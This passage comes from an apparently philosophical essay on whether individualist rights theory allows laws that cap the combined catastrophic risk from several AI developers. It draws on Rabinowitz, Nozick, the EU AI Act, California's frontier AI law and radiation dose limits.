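Individualist anarchists believe that every state violates rights. Their usual complaint, as Rabinowitz describes it, is that a state forbids people to enforce their own rights even if they never consented to the ban. Their complaint about an AI law would instead rest on the force principle. If no individual may close a developer, calling a group of people a legislature doesn't entitle them to close it either.

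Defenders of public authority can answer that a legislature's power isn't made up of powers that individuals had before it existed. On their view, people need a common procedure because it would be unreasonable for one person to impose his reading of everyone's rights on everyone else. But the anarchist can accept that rights are unclear and still deny that a majority may clarify them. Two neighbours who disagree about a fence can choose an arbitrator they both trust. If they can't agree on one, it doesn't follow that the other neighbours may appoint one for them.

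Nozick adds that sincere people who disagree may also disagree about how to settle the matter, "all the way up the ladder of procedures", even though we tend to think they should accept some fair procedure. Each side may even believe that losing would be worse than fighting, and one of them may be right. People who expect AI to kill everyone could believe this about a vote to permit it, and people who expect AI to cure their children could believe it about a vote to ban it.

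Nozick nevertheless thinks that people must tolerate methods of enforcing justice that are only slightly riskier than their own, and may forbid those that are far riskier. Rabinowitz relies on this concession when he says that people should obey laws close to the ones they think best. The concession helps when two sides disagree over whether a limit should be 1% or 1.2%, but not when one side puts the total risk from the ten developers at 10% and the other at 0.001%, since each will think that the other's rule is far from any acceptable one.

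In a note to his article, Rabinowitz admits that his view needs the fairness principle both to explain why people should obey laws they consider imperfect and to justify charging them for the institutions that make and enforce those laws. An anarchist could compare the lawmakers to the man who throws books into houses. Rabinowitz would reply that lawmakers prevent harm, as the ambulance does, but this reply has the same weaknesses as the ambulance case.

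The anarchist's position is consistent, but in the running example it means the teacher must either persuade every developer or accept a 4.9% chance of death. It also requires a definite natural right to impose a 0.5% risk when nine others are doing the same, which is hard to find in a tradition that, as Nozick admits, has never drawn a precise line. If nobody knows whether the developer had this right, the anarchist can't assume that a law takes it away.

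### What current law limits

Unlike voluntary accords, laws on AI bind companies that have not agreed to them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It presumes that such a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The company that provides the model must then test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine it for failing to comply.

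The Act's duties on "systemic" risk fall on each provider separately, and it doesn't specify how much risk all providers may create together or how they should divide it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 has the same structure. It requires large developers to publish and follow their own plans for managing catastrophic risk, and defines that risk by the harm a developer's model would materially contribute to. Ten companies could each follow a plan that accepted a 0.5% risk, and neither law has a rule for the combined risk.

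Other areas of law do limit total risk. A European directive of 2013 limits the radiation dose that a member of the public may receive to 1 millisievert a year, a dose that experts estimate carries about a one in 20,000 risk of fatal cancer. The limit applies to the sum of the doses from all authorised activities, such as nuclear power stations and laboratories. It excludes natural background radiation and a patient's own medical treatment, so the law also decides which risks count towards the total.

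Regulators then set a lower ceiling for each source. Britain uses the same annual limit and generally allows a new source to expose people nearby to at most 0.3 millisieverts a year. Someone who lived beside three such sources would still be within the limit. The ten developers need a similar rule, in which lawmakers start with the danger to one person and then work out what each developer may do.

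A ceiling on the risk from each source would be harder to apply to AI than to nuclear sites. Few people live close to four nuclear sites, so regulators can usually set the ceiling for one site without counting the others. But everyone is exposed to every AI developer that could cause a global catastrophe, so lawmakers would have to restrict the number of developers or lower the ceiling whenever a new developer started. Inspectors can also measure radiation, but nobody has a reliable way to measure a small risk of extinction.

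### Which parts of individualism survive

We can base limits on fairness or authority without rejecting step (3) completely. Hart thought that people who restrain themselves have a *right* to restraint from others, and a public rule would give the teacher a right that each developer keep to its share. In both cases, those who use force are responding to a violation. We would have to reject step (3) only if "right" means a right people would have in a state of nature, without cooperation or common rules.

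All these arguments are compatible with the claim that only individuals hold rights. They differ more over the other two claims:

| Argument | Are violations judged one agent's acts at a time? | May a group enforce only what its members could enforce alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Rabinowitz's revised fairness principle | No, because a developer owes restraint only if others restrain themselves | No, because the right to enforce depends on people cooperating |
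| Rabinowitz's democratic authority | Not when lawmakers divide the total, but yes once each developer has a fixed share | No, because only the chosen officials may make and enforce the rule |
| The Kantian authority | The same as for Rabinowitz's authority | No, although a person alone may make others join a legal order |
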